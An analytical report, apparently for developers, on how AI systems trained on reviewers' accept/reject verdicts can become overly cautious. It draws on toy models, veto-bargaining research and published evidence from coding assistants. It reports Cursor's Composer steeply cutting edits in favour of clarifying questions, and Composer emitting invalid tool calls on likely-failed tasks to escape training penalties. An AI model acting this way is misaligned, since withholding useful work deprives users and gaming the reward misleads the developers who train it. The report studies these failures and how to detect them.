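Each round, the proposer comes up with 1,000 possible proposals. Each has a known risk x, and the risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The reviewer accepts a proposal with probability 1 − x, so she accepts nearly all of the safest and almost none of the riskiest. In training, the proposer earns 0.5 for an acceptance, loses 0.5 for a rejection and gets 0 for staying silent. If p is the chance of acceptance, a proposal earns on average

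0.5p − 0.5(1 − p) = p − 0.5.

The acceptance threshold is therefore 0.5, and the proposer should withhold anything with a risk above 0.5.

A new proposer starts without this information and proposes everything. It then sorts the verdicts into 20 risk bands of 50 proposals each, estimates the acceptance rate in each band separately, and stops proposing from the ten bands where the rate is below half.

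| | Proposals | Accepted | Rejected | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| After learning | 500 | 375 | 125 | 125 |

So far the proposer has learned correctly. The reviewer has half as much to read and rejects a quarter as many proposals. The proposer gives up 125 proposals that she would have accepted, but it can't tell them apart from the 375 in the riskier half that she would have rejected. The remaining 125 rejections are all in the safer half, and the proposer no longer gets verdicts on the riskier half.

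The threshold depends on the rewards the developer sets. If the reward for an acceptance is a and the penalty for a rejection is r, the threshold is r/(a + r). With a at 0.5, increasing r from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, and the proposer then makes only 250 proposals. The rejection rate falls from 25 to 12.5 percent, although the reviewer hasn't changed and the proposer's estimates are no better.

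### When the reviewer becomes more lenient or stricter

Suppose the reviewer's team installs backup software that makes mistakes easy to undo, and she now accepts proposals with probability 1 − x/2. Even the riskiest proposal has a 50 percent chance of acceptance, so the proposer could offer all 1,000 without expecting a loss on any of them. But it still relies on first-round estimates for the riskier half, because it gets no new verdicts on proposals it withholds. It therefore keeps withholding those 500 proposals, although she would accept 62.5 percent of them.

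The proposer's results still improve, with rejections falling from 125 to 62.5 per round and earnings rising from 125 to 187.5. Offering everything would earn 250, but the proposer cannot learn this from the verdicts.

If the reviewer instead becomes stricter and accepts proposals of risk x with probability 1 − 2x, and none above a risk of 0.5, rejections double to 250 in the first round. In the riskiest band the proposer still uses, the rejection rate rises from 47.5 to 95 percent. The proposer then has enough evidence to cut back to the 250 proposals with a risk below 0.25.

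The proposer may be slow to cut back. If it estimates each band's acceptance rate from the most recent verdicts there, it cuts back after one round. If it averages all its verdicts and already has ten rounds of old ones, it takes 46 more rounds to drop the band between 0.25 and 0.3, where acceptance has fallen from 72.5 to 45 percent. With either method, every new round moves the estimate toward the current acceptance rate.

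Suppose the proposer has cut back and the reviewer then returns to her original standard, 1 − x. The proposer doesn't detect the change and keeps withholding 250 proposals that it used to make, though she would again accept 62.5 percent of them. Its earnings settle at about 94 instead of 125. If her standards rise and fall over several years, the proposer ends up matching the strictest standard that lasted long enough for it to learn. The calendar assistant does this on a small scale when it treats a few weeks of strictness in January as permanent.

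### Estimating one risk band from another

The proposer is trapped partly because it estimates each band separately. A model that fits one line to all the verdicts can escape. After the reviewer becomes more lenient, the acceptance rate in the safer half follows the line 1 − x/2, where x is risk. Extended into the riskier half, the line predicts 62.5 percent acceptance at a risk of 0.75 and 50 percent at a risk of 1, so the proposer starts making those proposals again.

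A single round of 500 verdicts gives the slope of the line with a standard error of about 0.1. If the estimate were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the proposer would still extend its range to a risk of about 0.875, and the next round of verdicts would help correct the error.

This works because the reviewer became more lenient about safe and risky proposals alike. Suppose the backup software covers only large changes, so that she now accepts 75 percent of proposals with a risk above 0.5 and treats the others as before. Verdicts in the safer half still follow 1 − x, so the line still predicts that she will reject most risky proposals. The calendar assistant has the same difficulty because the end of the colleague's training affects only Monday mornings, and the assistant can't learn about that change from verdicts on Thursday meetings.

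Extrapolation can also lead a proposer to make proposals that are too risky. If the reviewer became more lenient only about safe proposals, the line would wrongly predict that she would accept risky ones too. The proposer would then make risky proposals, and her rejections would correct the prediction.

Valdrighi and colleagues' method for bounding unseen outcomes suggests a more gradual approach. Suppose the proposer knows that acceptance never falls by more than 1 percentage point for each 0.01 of added risk. Once the reviewer accepts a proposal of risk x with probability 1 − x/2, acceptance is 75 percent at a risk of 0.5, so it must be at least 50 percent up to a risk of 0.75. The proposer extends its range to 0.75 and finds 62.5 percent acceptance there, which justifies extending to 0.875. The next round reaches 0.9375, and each round halves the remaining distance to full coverage.

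The method needs a margin at the edge to start from. If backup software covers only large changes, acceptance just below a risk of 0.5 is still about 50 percent, so the proposer stays where it is. The method also needs a reasonable assumed limit on how fast acceptance can fall. In the lending simulation, assuming a limit half the true size brought the learner closer to the stable model (a distance of 0.159 instead of 0.212), although the theoretical guarantee no longer held. An assumed limit that is somewhat too low can therefore work well, at least when outcomes vary as smoothly as they did in that simulation.

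### Good proposals lost by chance

A proposer can become too cautious even if the reviewer's standards never change. Suppose it tries each type of proposal five times, such as shortening a meeting or moving it to the afternoon, and drops the type if the reviewer accepts fewer than three. A type that she accepts 60 percent of the time is worth proposing, but its chance of being dropped is

0.4⁵ + (5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴) + (10 × 0.6² × 0.4³) = 0.317.

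By symmetry, a type she accepts only 40 percent of the time has the same 31.7 percent chance of being kept. With 100 types of each kind, the proposer drops about 32 good ones and keeps about 32 bad ones.

The errors don't stay balanced. Suppose the proposer makes 20 more proposals of each surviving type and then drops any type with an overall acceptance rate below half.

| Verdicts on each surviving type | Good types dropped, of 100 | Bad types kept, of 100 |
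|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 25 | 38 | 9 |

As more verdicts arrive, the number of bad types falls towards zero. The 32 good types dropped at the start never return, and the second check removes another six. This is the hot stove effect applied to proposals. A proposer that waited for 25 verdicts before dropping anything would lose only about 15 good types, but it would make nearly 1,400 extra proposals of types that the reviewer usually rejects.

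Luck also leads identical proposers to different habits. If a reviewer accepts each of ten proposal types 60 percent of the time, the chance that a proposer keeps all ten after the first five trials is about 2 percent. Two identical proposers with equally demanding reviewers would keep exactly the same types only about once in 300 cases.

Any of the 1,024 possible sets of surviving types can be stable. Once the proposer has enough verdicts on the types it kept, retraining confirms its estimates for those types and leaves the others unchanged, because there is no new data on them. Even the empty set is stable, because a proposer that withholds everything gets no verdicts.

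If a developer pools verdicts from many reviewers, unlucky early rejections can suppress a type of proposal for everyone. Denrell describes a similar problem with online reviews, where poor ratings persist because people avoid the products that received them.

### The proposer's distribution map

In the notation of performative prediction, θ is the proposer's list of estimated acceptance rates, and D(θ) is the distribution of proposals the reviewer sees, together with her verdicts. In the basic model, θ affects only which proposals she sees, not her standards.

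Two conditions of the convergence theorem fail here. The sensitivity condition rules out jumps in D(θ), but if the estimate for a band falls from 51 to 49 percent, all 50 of its proposals disappear at once. The loss also isn't strongly convex. A withheld band adds no cases to new data, so estimates of 10 and 49 percent for it have the same loss.

Farina and Perdomo note that strong feedback can leave no single stable model. The proposer instead has many stable models, and luck and history determine which one it reaches. Hardt works out when retraining on a mixture of real and model-generated data removes the starting model's influence. If the proposer keeps a separate estimate for each band, that influence never disappears for a band it withholds, because it receives no new verdicts there.

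Regularization would add the missing curvature, but it can't show how the reviewer would judge the withheld proposals. If the proposer trains only on its latest round, a penalty that pulls estimates towards 60 percent would bring back every withheld band, and one that pulls them towards 40 percent would keep them all withheld, regardless of what the reviewer would now accept.

Prediction error is also a poor guide to whether the proposer is too cautious, because verdicts on risky proposals are harder to predict. When the reviewer accepts with probability 1 − x/2, a proposer with perfect estimates has an average squared loss of 0.104 if it offers only the safer half of its proposals and 0.167 if it offers all of them. A developer who watched only this loss would think the proposer got worse when it resumed making useful proposals, even though its earnings rose by a third.

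The information missing from the proposer's data differs from what lenders and police forces lack.

| System | What exists without the system's action | What is missing | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | An application | Whether the applicant would have repaid | Records from other lenders |
| Police patrols | A crime | An officer's record of it | Reports from residents |
| AI proposer | At most, an internal draft | The reviewer's verdict | The reviewer, if someone asks her |

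A proposal that is never made has no verdict to recover, whereas a crime on an unpatrolled street has still happened. A developer can recover some of the missing information by logging the drafts that the proposer withholds, much as a bank keeps a file of refused applications. This works only if the system drafts proposals and then filters them. Training on verdicts may also teach a language model not to draft such proposals at all, which would leave nothing to log.

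### What a low rejection rate can mean

After the reviewer became more lenient, she rejected 12.5 percent of the proposals she saw. Three different situations produce exactly that figure:

- The proposer has learned well. The reviewer accepts with probability 1 − x/2 up to a risk of 0.5 and has a firm rule against anything riskier.
- The proposer is too cautious. The reviewer would accept with probability 1 − x/2 at every level of risk.
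- The reviewer is inattentive. Her real standard is 1 − x, but she reads only half of the proposals, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. Her chance of approving a proposal is 0.5 + 0.5(1 − x), which equals 1 − x/2.

In each situation, the proposer makes 500 proposals and the reviewer rejects 62.5. The rejection rates also match in every risk band, so no analysis of the verdicts can distinguish the three situations. The situations differ in what would happen to the withheld proposals and in how many bad proposals get through.

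| Situation | Withheld proposals she would approve | Withheld proposals she would approve after reading | Approvals per round that reading would have prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good learning | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Excessive caution | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| Inattentive reviewer | 62.5% | 25% | 62.5 |

If the proposer tried some risky proposals, the results would distinguish good learning from excessive caution. But this would do harm if the reviewer were inattentive. She would approve 62.5 percent of the risky proposals, and the proposer would learn to offer all 1,000 proposals. The number that she approved but would have rejected on reading would then rise from 62.5 to 250 per round. The proposer would be learning from what she approves, which may differ from what she would approve if she were paying attention.

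The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on government requests for surveillance. Critics have called it a rubber stamp because official statistics suggest that it approves more than 99 percent of applications. The court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, explained in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* that these statistics cover only final applications.

The government normally submits a draft to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff reviews the draft and often phones the government with questions. The staff then tell the government the judge's preliminary view, and the government can add information, amend the request, ask for a hearing or drop the matter. From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 percent of matters. *Is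 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp*, in the Stanford Law Review Online, suggests that this early feedback may be an important reason for the court's nearly perfect approval rate. Judge James Boasberg later put the figure at about 20 percent, according to Law360's *US judge says FISA court not rubber stamp for US intelligence agencies*.

These figures show that the court influences requests it never formally rejects, but not whether it approves the others too readily. Walton also cautioned that whether a change was substantial, and whether the court had caused it, could be a matter of judgment.

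Counting drafts as well as final applications helps outsiders see this influence. The Department of Justice's report on surveillance applications in 2025 gives both the government's count of final applications and the court administrators' count of proposed ones. The equivalent for an AI proposer would be to publish the number of withheld drafts alongside the rejection rate.

### Anticipated reactions

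In the 1930s, the political scientist Carl Friedrich named this kind of hidden influence the rule of anticipated reactions. People often adjust their plans in advance to avoid opposition, so those who could oppose them have influence that leaves little trace. Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, had said privately that public opinion had forced the office to change policy only once, in a dispute over Venezuela. Friedrich objected that officials considered the likely reactions of Parliament and the public almost daily, which was why they so seldom had to reverse course. By his rule, even one reversal traced to a person or group suggests that they have wide influence over other decisions. Likewise, the four rejections in January affected months of proposals about the calendar.

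The rule is hard to test, because no conflict could also mean no influence. Weingast and Moran faced this problem with the US Federal Trade Commission in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982). Congress seldom held hearings on the agency or punished it. Either Congress had lost control, or the agency followed Congress's wishes so closely that punishment was rarely necessary.

To find out which, they compared the agency's choice of cases with the voting records of the senators who oversaw it. Between 1964 and 1976, when those senators were more favorable to consumer activism, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer law on lending and a smaller share under an older law protecting small businesses. After the 1976 election, nearly all the oversight subcommittee's members changed. The subcommittee's average score for liberal voting fell from 57 in 1977 to 26 in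 1979, and Congress then punished the agency for policies that the previous members had encouraged.

Weingast and Moran concluded that Congress had been in control all along. Their evidence covers only one agency, and both the senators and the agency may have been responding to changes in public opinion. But their method of checking whether behaviour changes when the overseer's preferences change is useful. An AI proposer with separate risk bands would pass this test if its reviewer became stricter and fail it if she became more lenient, so testing only one kind of change could mislead.

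### Vetoes that shape bills

Political scientists have studied proposers and reviewers most closely in the case of legislatures and presidents. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reviews the main models. In the simplest, a policy is a point on a line, and each side prefers points closer to its own ideal. Suppose the current policy is 0, Congress wants 1 and the president wants 0.3. The president will accept anything between 0 and 0.6, since 0.6 is as far from 0.3 as 0 is. If Congress knows this and can't override a veto, it passes a bill at 0.6, and the president signs it.

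Without veto power, the policy would have been 1, so the president has moved it by 0.4 without vetoing anything. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can't infer anything about how much power the veto gives from how often presidents use it.

Vetoes occur in these models when Congress is unsure what the president will accept. In one example, the president's ideal is either 0.25 or 0.6. The tougher president accepts nothing above 0.5, while the moderate one would accept 1. Congress can propose 0.5, which either president would accept, or risk a veto by proposing 1. The risk is worthwhile if the chance of facing the tougher president is below one half.

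An AI proposer weighs the chance of rejection much as Congress does, but Congress pushes for the policy it prefers, while the proposer in the model cares only about verdicts. Congress can also learn about the president's limits from what he says before it proposes a bill. In a model of veto threats by Steven Matthews, a president who would accept Congress's favorite bill can make an accommodating speech, and Congress then proposes that bill. A president who makes a threat gets a larger concession, even though he may be bluffing. Cameron and McCarty report that data on presidents from Truman to Clinton strongly support the model. The manager could do the equivalent of making an accommodating speech by telling the calendar assistant in April that Monday mornings are free, if the assistant can use such information.

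Presidents may also veto bills they prefer to the current policy. In the example above, the moderate president prefers 1 to 0. But if a veto would convince Congress that he is the tougher kind, its next bill would be at 0.5, which he likes much better. He gains from the veto if the chance of a second bill is above 40 percent. A reviewer who knows that a proposer learns from her verdicts has a similar incentive to reject tolerable proposals in the hope of better ones. If the proposer treats every proposal she rejects as one she finds intolerable, it will underestimate what she would accept.

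Congress can allow for such tactics. One model predicts that it will concede most to a new president, who has the most to gain from a tough reputation, and less as the term goes on. Consistent with this, presidents' average support in Congress declined over time under divided government but not under unified government. A proposer that simply averages verdicts makes no such allowance, so it does not become less cautious as the reviewer's reasons for appearing tough weaken.

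*Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows that when a proposer makes repeated offers and both sides are patient, the veto player's private knowledge of their own preferences can largely cancel the proposer's bargaining power. Under some conditions, though, the proposer can do as well as if it could commit to its future offers.

A proposer can also offer a choice. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) studies a proposer who doesn't know what the other side would veto and offers a menu, from which the veto player picks one option or rejects them all. Sometimes the proposer does best by offering the full range, and the veto player then often gets their ideal outcome. An AI proposer could also use menus to learn. If the calendar assistant offered three times for client calls, including Monday morning, the manager's choice could show that Mondays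 were free again without the assistant having a proposal rejected.

### Reviewers who judge by what they have seen

The calculations so far assume that the proposer doesn't affect the reviewer's standards. But a reviewer may judge each proposal against others she has seen recently. Let m be the average risk of the proposals in the previous round, and suppose she accepts a proposal with probability

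1 − x + k(m − 0.5),

where k measures how strongly the comparison affects her. With k = 0.5, a reviewer who has just seen all 1,000 proposals applies the original standard, because m is 0.5. When the proposer cuts back to the safer half, m falls to 0.25, and every proposal's chance of acceptance drops by 12.5 percentage points. Proposals with a risk between 0.375 and 0.5 are no longer worth making. Dropping them lowers m again, and the reviewer becomes stricter still.

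The highest risk the proposer accepts falls from 0.5 to 0.375, then to 0.344, and settles at one third. The proposer then makes 333 proposals, of which the reviewer rejects 111. The rejection rate rises from 25 to 33 percent even though the proposals become safer. With k = 1, the highest accepted risk halves every round, and the proposer eventually stops making proposals.

A reviewer might instead become warier after risky proposals and more trusting after safe ones. If k is −0.5, cutting back to the safer half raises every proposal's chance of acceptance by 12.5 percentage points, and proposals with a risk of up to 0.625 become worth making. A proposer with separate risk bands never discovers that these riskier proposals have become worthwhile. If it did expand to include them, they would reduce her trust somewhat, and the limit would settle at 0.6. These values of k are hypothetical, and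 real reviewers may not react in either way.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails for reviewers like these, because their verdicts also depend on earlier proposals. Farina and Perdomo apply their results to stateful performative prediction, a version of the theory that allows for this dependence. If the reviewer remembers only the last round, as in these examples, a developer could also keep one version of the proposer in use until the reviewer's standards settled, then treat the resulting data as D(θ).

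A reviewer may not know what she would accept. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023), neither side knows the veto player's ideal policy at first, and the proposer decides how much information to produce about it. An assistant that withholds a new kind of proposal may leave its reviewer similarly unsure of her own preferences. If the manager has never tried a week without a Monday meeting, she may not be able to say reliably whether she would approve one.

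## Evidence from coding assistants trained on users' verdicts

Coding assistants are the closest real systems to the proposer in this model. The assistant shows a suggestion in grey text as a programmer types. The programmer presses a key to accept it, or rejects it by continuing to type. Companies use these verdicts to train their assistants to make fewer unwanted suggestions. Most of the evidence comes from those companies, which choose what to publish about their own products.

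### Filtering out likely rejections

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied two weeks of records from 535 programmers at Microsoft who used GitHub Copilot, one of the first widely used coding assistants. The programmers accepted 33,523 of the 168,807 suggestions Copilot showed them, or about 20 percent.

A suggestion costs time to read even if the programmer rejects it. If the programmer accepts it, editing it replaces writing the code from scratch. Showing it therefore saves time only if the chance of acceptance is above

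(reading time + waiting time) / (writing time − editing time).

For example, if reading takes 3 seconds, writing 20 and editing 5, with no wait, the threshold is 3/15, or 20 percent.

The researchers couldn't predict these times well, so their filter uses only the estimated chance of acceptance. Before Copilot generates anything, one model makes a prediction from the code and the programmer's recent behaviour. If the prediction is confident enough, the filter uses it to decide immediately whether to show a suggestion. Otherwise, Copilot generates a suggestion, and the filter uses a second model to evaluate it and decide whether to show it.

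On past records, the filter could hide 25.3 percent of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7 percent of those. A more aggressive setting hid 52.9 percent, of which programmers had rejected 91.3 percent. The table applies these figures to 1,000 suggestions with the test data's acceptance rate of 22.5 percent.

| Setting | Shown | Accepted | Rejected | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
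| No filter | 1,000 | 225 | 775 | 22.5% |
| Hide 25.3% | 747 | 212 | 535 | 28.3% |
| Hide 52.9% | 471 | 179 | 292 | 38.0% |

The aggressive setting removes most of the suggestions that programmers had rejected, but also a fifth of those they had accepted. The paper gives a higher acceptance rate for this setting, 45.6 percent, because its formula undercounts the accepted suggestions that the filter hides.

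This test was possible only because programmers had already seen every suggestion. Once the filter is in use, the suggestions it hides get no verdicts. The filter also uses the programmer's last five actions, so a run of rejections can make it hide the next suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a filter with too little data about a programmer's work could hide useful suggestions.

Rejections are also an unreliable guide to quality. In a smaller dataset, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing when each of 1,096 suggestions appeared. A model given these labels predicted the programmers' verdicts with 83.6 percent accuracy, compared with 61.9 percent without them. A programmer who is thinking or reading documentation may ignore good code.

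Companies were already using simpler filters. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a 2025 post by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain for the code editor company Cursor, describes one that an outside programmer found in Copilot in 2022. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, including the user's verdict on the previous suggestion, and skipped the new suggestion if the score was below 15 percent.

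More recent filters rely on longer histories. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, used 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Their model predicted verdicts with 92.2 percent accuracy on data with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. One of its most important inputs was the share of suggestions the developer had recently accepted. The study didn't test the model as a filter, but if a company used it that way, a developer who rejected many suggestions one week might see few the next, and so have little chance to raise that share.

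### Why acceptance is a poor reward

A company could also use the estimated chance of acceptance to choose between suggestions, but this favours short ones. If each line has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all five lines of a five-line suggestion are right only 59 percent of the time.

Mozannar and colleagues tested this on 164 programming problems with known solutions. They used a model trained on users' verdicts on Copilot suggestions to score successively longer beginnings of each correct solution. When the prompt already included some of the solution's code, the highest-scoring beginning was often a fragment. For more than 60 problems it ended within the first fifth of the solution, and for at least 40 it was a single token (a word or part of one). This pattern didn't appear when the prompt contained only a description of the problem. It may partly reflect the training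 data, since Copilot may have tended to show short suggestions.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) explains that the company originally optimized Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. For example, accepting 40 of 100 suggestions that are 10 characters long adds at most 400 characters, while accepting 25 of 100 that are 60 characters long can add 1,500.

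GitHub's new model increased accepted and retained characters by 20 percent and the acceptance rate by 12 percent. An early version padded its suggestions with comments, so GitHub added safeguards against unnecessary ones.

A coding assistant can become more cautious without making fewer suggestions. If it learns to offer one safe line instead of a whole function, its rejection rate falls, but a count of its suggestions doesn't reveal the change.

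### Training a model to stay silent

Cursor used users' verdicts to train its suggestion model, Tab, which handles more than 400 million requests a day. The company trained Tab not to produce unwanted suggestions, instead of adding a filter to block them. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted scores p − 0.25 on average, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when p is above 25 percent. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other parts of the code.

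Cursor trains Tab by reinforcement learning, which tries random variations in the model's behaviour. The method needs users' verdicts on the current model's suggestions, so Cursor deploys each new version to users and collects fresh data. Each round of deployment and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The new model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and its accept rate was 28 percent higher. The post doesn't give the old rate. The table's figures are based on an assumed old rate of 30 percent and on treating the 28 percent as a relative increase, which makes the new rate 38.4 percent.

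| Model | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| New | 790 | 303 | 487 |

On this reading, the number of accepted suggestions rises by about 1 percent whatever the starting rate, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. Rejections fall by 30 percent in this example, but that figure depends on the assumed starting rate.

This is a good result for programmers, and it doesn't suggest that Tab became too cautious overall. Hiding 210 of the old suggestions, however well chosen, could not have increased the number accepted, so the new model must also have improved some suggestions or made good ones in new places. But the model could have stopped making 37 useful suggestions and gained 40 others, and the totals would not show the loss.

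Random variation gives Tab some chance to rediscover a suggestion that programmers have come to want, but this chance shrinks as the model learns to avoid it. Suppose a simple model shows one kind of suggestion with probability q = σ(s), where s is a score that training adjusts. The average reward is q(p − 0.25), and its slope with respect to s is

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25).

If the acceptance rate rises to 65 percent, the slope is 0.1 when q is 50 percent but only about 0.004 when q is 1 percent, so the model starts to relearn about 25 times more slowly at the lower q. The model also leaves less to inspect than a filter does, because it may never generate the suggestion.

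### Composer's clarifying questions

Cursor later applied similar training to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor blog, 26 March 2026) describes a process that turns users' responses into rewards and can produce a new version of Composer every five hours.

Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits. A bad edit could lower the reward, but Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to respond to risky requests by asking clarifying questions instead of editing.

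Some of this was desirable, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly. But because of what the post calls a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to avoid edits never reversed, and editing rates fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the behaviour.

The lack of a penalty for unwritten code can't fully explain the decline in edits. Tab's simplified reward also gives zero for showing no suggestion, but a suggestion with a 60 percent chance of acceptance earns 0.35 on average, so training still favors making it. Edits would keep falling only if avoiding them earned a higher reward even when they would probably succeed. A reward that only subtracted points for bad edits would have this effect, because even an edit with a 95 percent chance of success would have a negative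 average reward, while asking a question would score zero. It is unclear from the post whether Composer's reward worked this way.

Composer also found a way to avoid penalties for failed tasks. To read a file or run a command, it has to make a tool call in the correct format. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained invalid calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it received no penalty for those failures.

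Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. A task with a 30 percent chance of success then scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call avoids that penalty by removing the example from the training data. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples. The agent's own behaviour had determined which outcomes entered its training data, much as a lender's refusals determine which repayment outcomes it observes. Unlike repayments on refused loans, the broken calls had happened, so Cursor could put them back.

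The clarifying questions were a different problem from the calendar assistant's reluctance to move Monday meetings. The calendar assistant's estimate is out of date, and a few new proposals would begin to correct it. Composer's reward favoured asking questions, so if Cursor had made Composer edit more often without changing the reward, training would have pushed it back towards questions.

The episode is therefore evidence that training on users' responses can make an agent too reluctant to act, but not that missing verdicts can keep it too reluctant. The evidence also comes from one company's brief post about its own system, which doesn't specify the faulty reward or compare the useful edits lost with the bad ones avoided.

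Because Cursor monitored how often Composer edited code, it could see the agent making fewer edits. If it had tracked only the share of edits that stayed in the code, the results might have improved as the agent stopped attempting risky ones.

Training can narrow an agent's behaviour even without live users. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a later version trained in simulated coding sessions sometimes began using only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to correct such habits. The narrowing wasn't general, though, since both the model's average result and its best result from several attempts improved during training.

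### Checking whether silence is justified

A coding assistant can make too few suggestions even if it hasn't learned from rejections. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a feature that predicts a programmer's next change. GitHub first trained its model on pull requests, which are finished changes that programmers submit for review. The model tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. The pull requests contained almost no examples where the right action was to leave the code alone, so such examples can't have caused this behavior. GitHub got better results by training on recordings of people editing code.

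Developers later complained that the feature made too many suggestions. GitHub added more training examples with no edit and adjusted the threshold for making a suggestion. The table compares each 2025 release with the version then in use. The last column assumes that the published changes are relative.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Implied number accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
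| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The May release had a result like Cursor's, with fewer interruptions and about as many acceptances. The November release seems to have avoided many unwanted suggestions but lost a few that users would have accepted. Many developers would welcome that trade, but some had asked GitHub for a more assertive assistant. Windsurf, another maker of coding tools, lets users choose how aggressively its assistant makes suggestions.

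In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams describe a newer model whose reward comes mainly from a language model acting as a judge. The teams refined the judge's instructions with the help of users' past verdicts. If the reference answer is an edit and the model suggests nothing, the judge decides whether that was acceptable. Suggesting nothing can therefore fail, whereas it always earns 0 in Tab's simplified reward.

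The teams also tested how often the model stayed silent in recorded situations where programmers had accepted or rejected an earlier suggestion. A good model should stay silent more often where they had rejected one. Before reinforcement learning, the model stayed silent 1.59 times as often in situations with a rejected suggestion as in those with an accepted one. After reinforcement learning, it did so 2.23 times as often. The higher ratio could mean, for instance, silence in 20 percent of the situations with an accepted suggestion and about 45 percent of those with a rejected one.

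The teams used the same recordings to refine the judge, so the result may be too favourable. These two rates also can't measure the loss of suggestions that the earlier model had already learned to withhold, because programmers gave no verdict on them.

Suppressing a suggestion after a programmer ignores it can work well. Copilot sometimes showed an ignored suggestion again in a different form. When the teams stopped this, users dismissed 22.4 percent fewer suggestions. Acceptances fell by 1.5 percent, give or take 5.9 points, so the experiment found no clear loss but couldn't rule out one of about 7 percent. Most of the teams' experiments lasted one or two weeks, which is too short to show whether an assistant keeps withholding suggestions after the reason for withholding them has gone.

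*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record from Tencent's coding assistant, which had more than 10,000 daily users. The method learns from the code that programmers eventually write, whether they accept a suggestion, change it or replace it. That code can reveal a missed opportunity even when the assistant made no suggestion. The calendar assistant would get similar information only if the manager moved the Monday meeting herself.

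Some training examples had an empty suggestion, which taught the assistant when to suggest nothing. Too many of these made it overly conservative. With 50,000 examples, the best mixture had one empty example for every ten with code, and larger datasets needed a smaller share of empty ones.

Over five months, the acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent, a relative increase of 39 percent. The assistant's share of all code written rose from 35.2 to 38.3 percent, a relative increase of only 9 percent, so the assistant was probably making fewer or shorter suggestions even as it contributed more of the code overall.

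The Tencent team kept changing its methods during those months, so the figures don't show the effect of repeated retraining alone. None of these companies has published long-term data on how many useful suggestions its assistant withholds as retraining continues.

### Agents that learn from approvals and denials

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Several papers from 2026 propose learning from users' answers so that agents can ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) suggests, as a direction for research, training a small model on each user's past approvals and denials, with learned preferences that can fade over time. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that can allow an action, deny it or ask the user, and should ask less often as it learns.

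As in the hot stove effect, users are less likely to notice a wrongful automatic denial than a wrongful approval, because a denied action produces no result. But a wrongful approval can do much more damage, so making denials easier to reverse isn't always safer.

Cursor's training cycle of a few hours is unusually short. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers of coding agents still largely extract feedback from old logs and use it in later rounds of training.

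Users' answers to permission requests may also be poor training data. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7 percent of the software practitioners surveyed believed that they read these requests carefully. Some gave blanket approval but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. An agent trained on their answers would learn partly from approvals given without considering the specific request.

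## Detecting and correcting excessive caution

In ordinary use, users judge only the suggestions a coding assistant shows them, so a developer who suspects it is too cautious has to collect evidence about the withheld ones deliberately. Keeping better records takes little effort. Asking a reviewer to judge withheld suggestions takes up her time, and if her approval puts a suggestion into effect, she may also approve something harmful.

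### Recording what the proposer withholds

A log of suppressed drafts should include each draft's estimated chance of acceptance, the acceptance threshold and the date of the last verdict on a similar proposal. In April, the calendar assistant's entry for moving the Monday meeting would show an estimate of 48 percent, a threshold of 50 percent and a last verdict in January. That estimate is old enough and close enough to the threshold to be worth checking, unlike an estimate of 3 percent based on 200 verdicts from last week.

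Tracking the number of proposals helps the developer explain changes in the rejection rate. In the model of the proposer, the rate halved both when the reviewer became more lenient and when the proposer cut back from 500 proposals a round to the safest 250, but the number of proposals fell only in the second case. The developer should also track the range of proposals, such as the highest risk or the longest edit, because a proposer can make just as many proposals while replacing ambitious ones with trivial ones.

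These records can't show whether the proposer's estimates are right, because good learning, excessive caution and an inattentive reviewer can all produce the same figures.

Before collecting more verdicts, the developer should also check whether the reward favours withholding proposals, because new verdicts can't correct that problem. The reward for Cursor's Composer may have had it.

### A second reviewer

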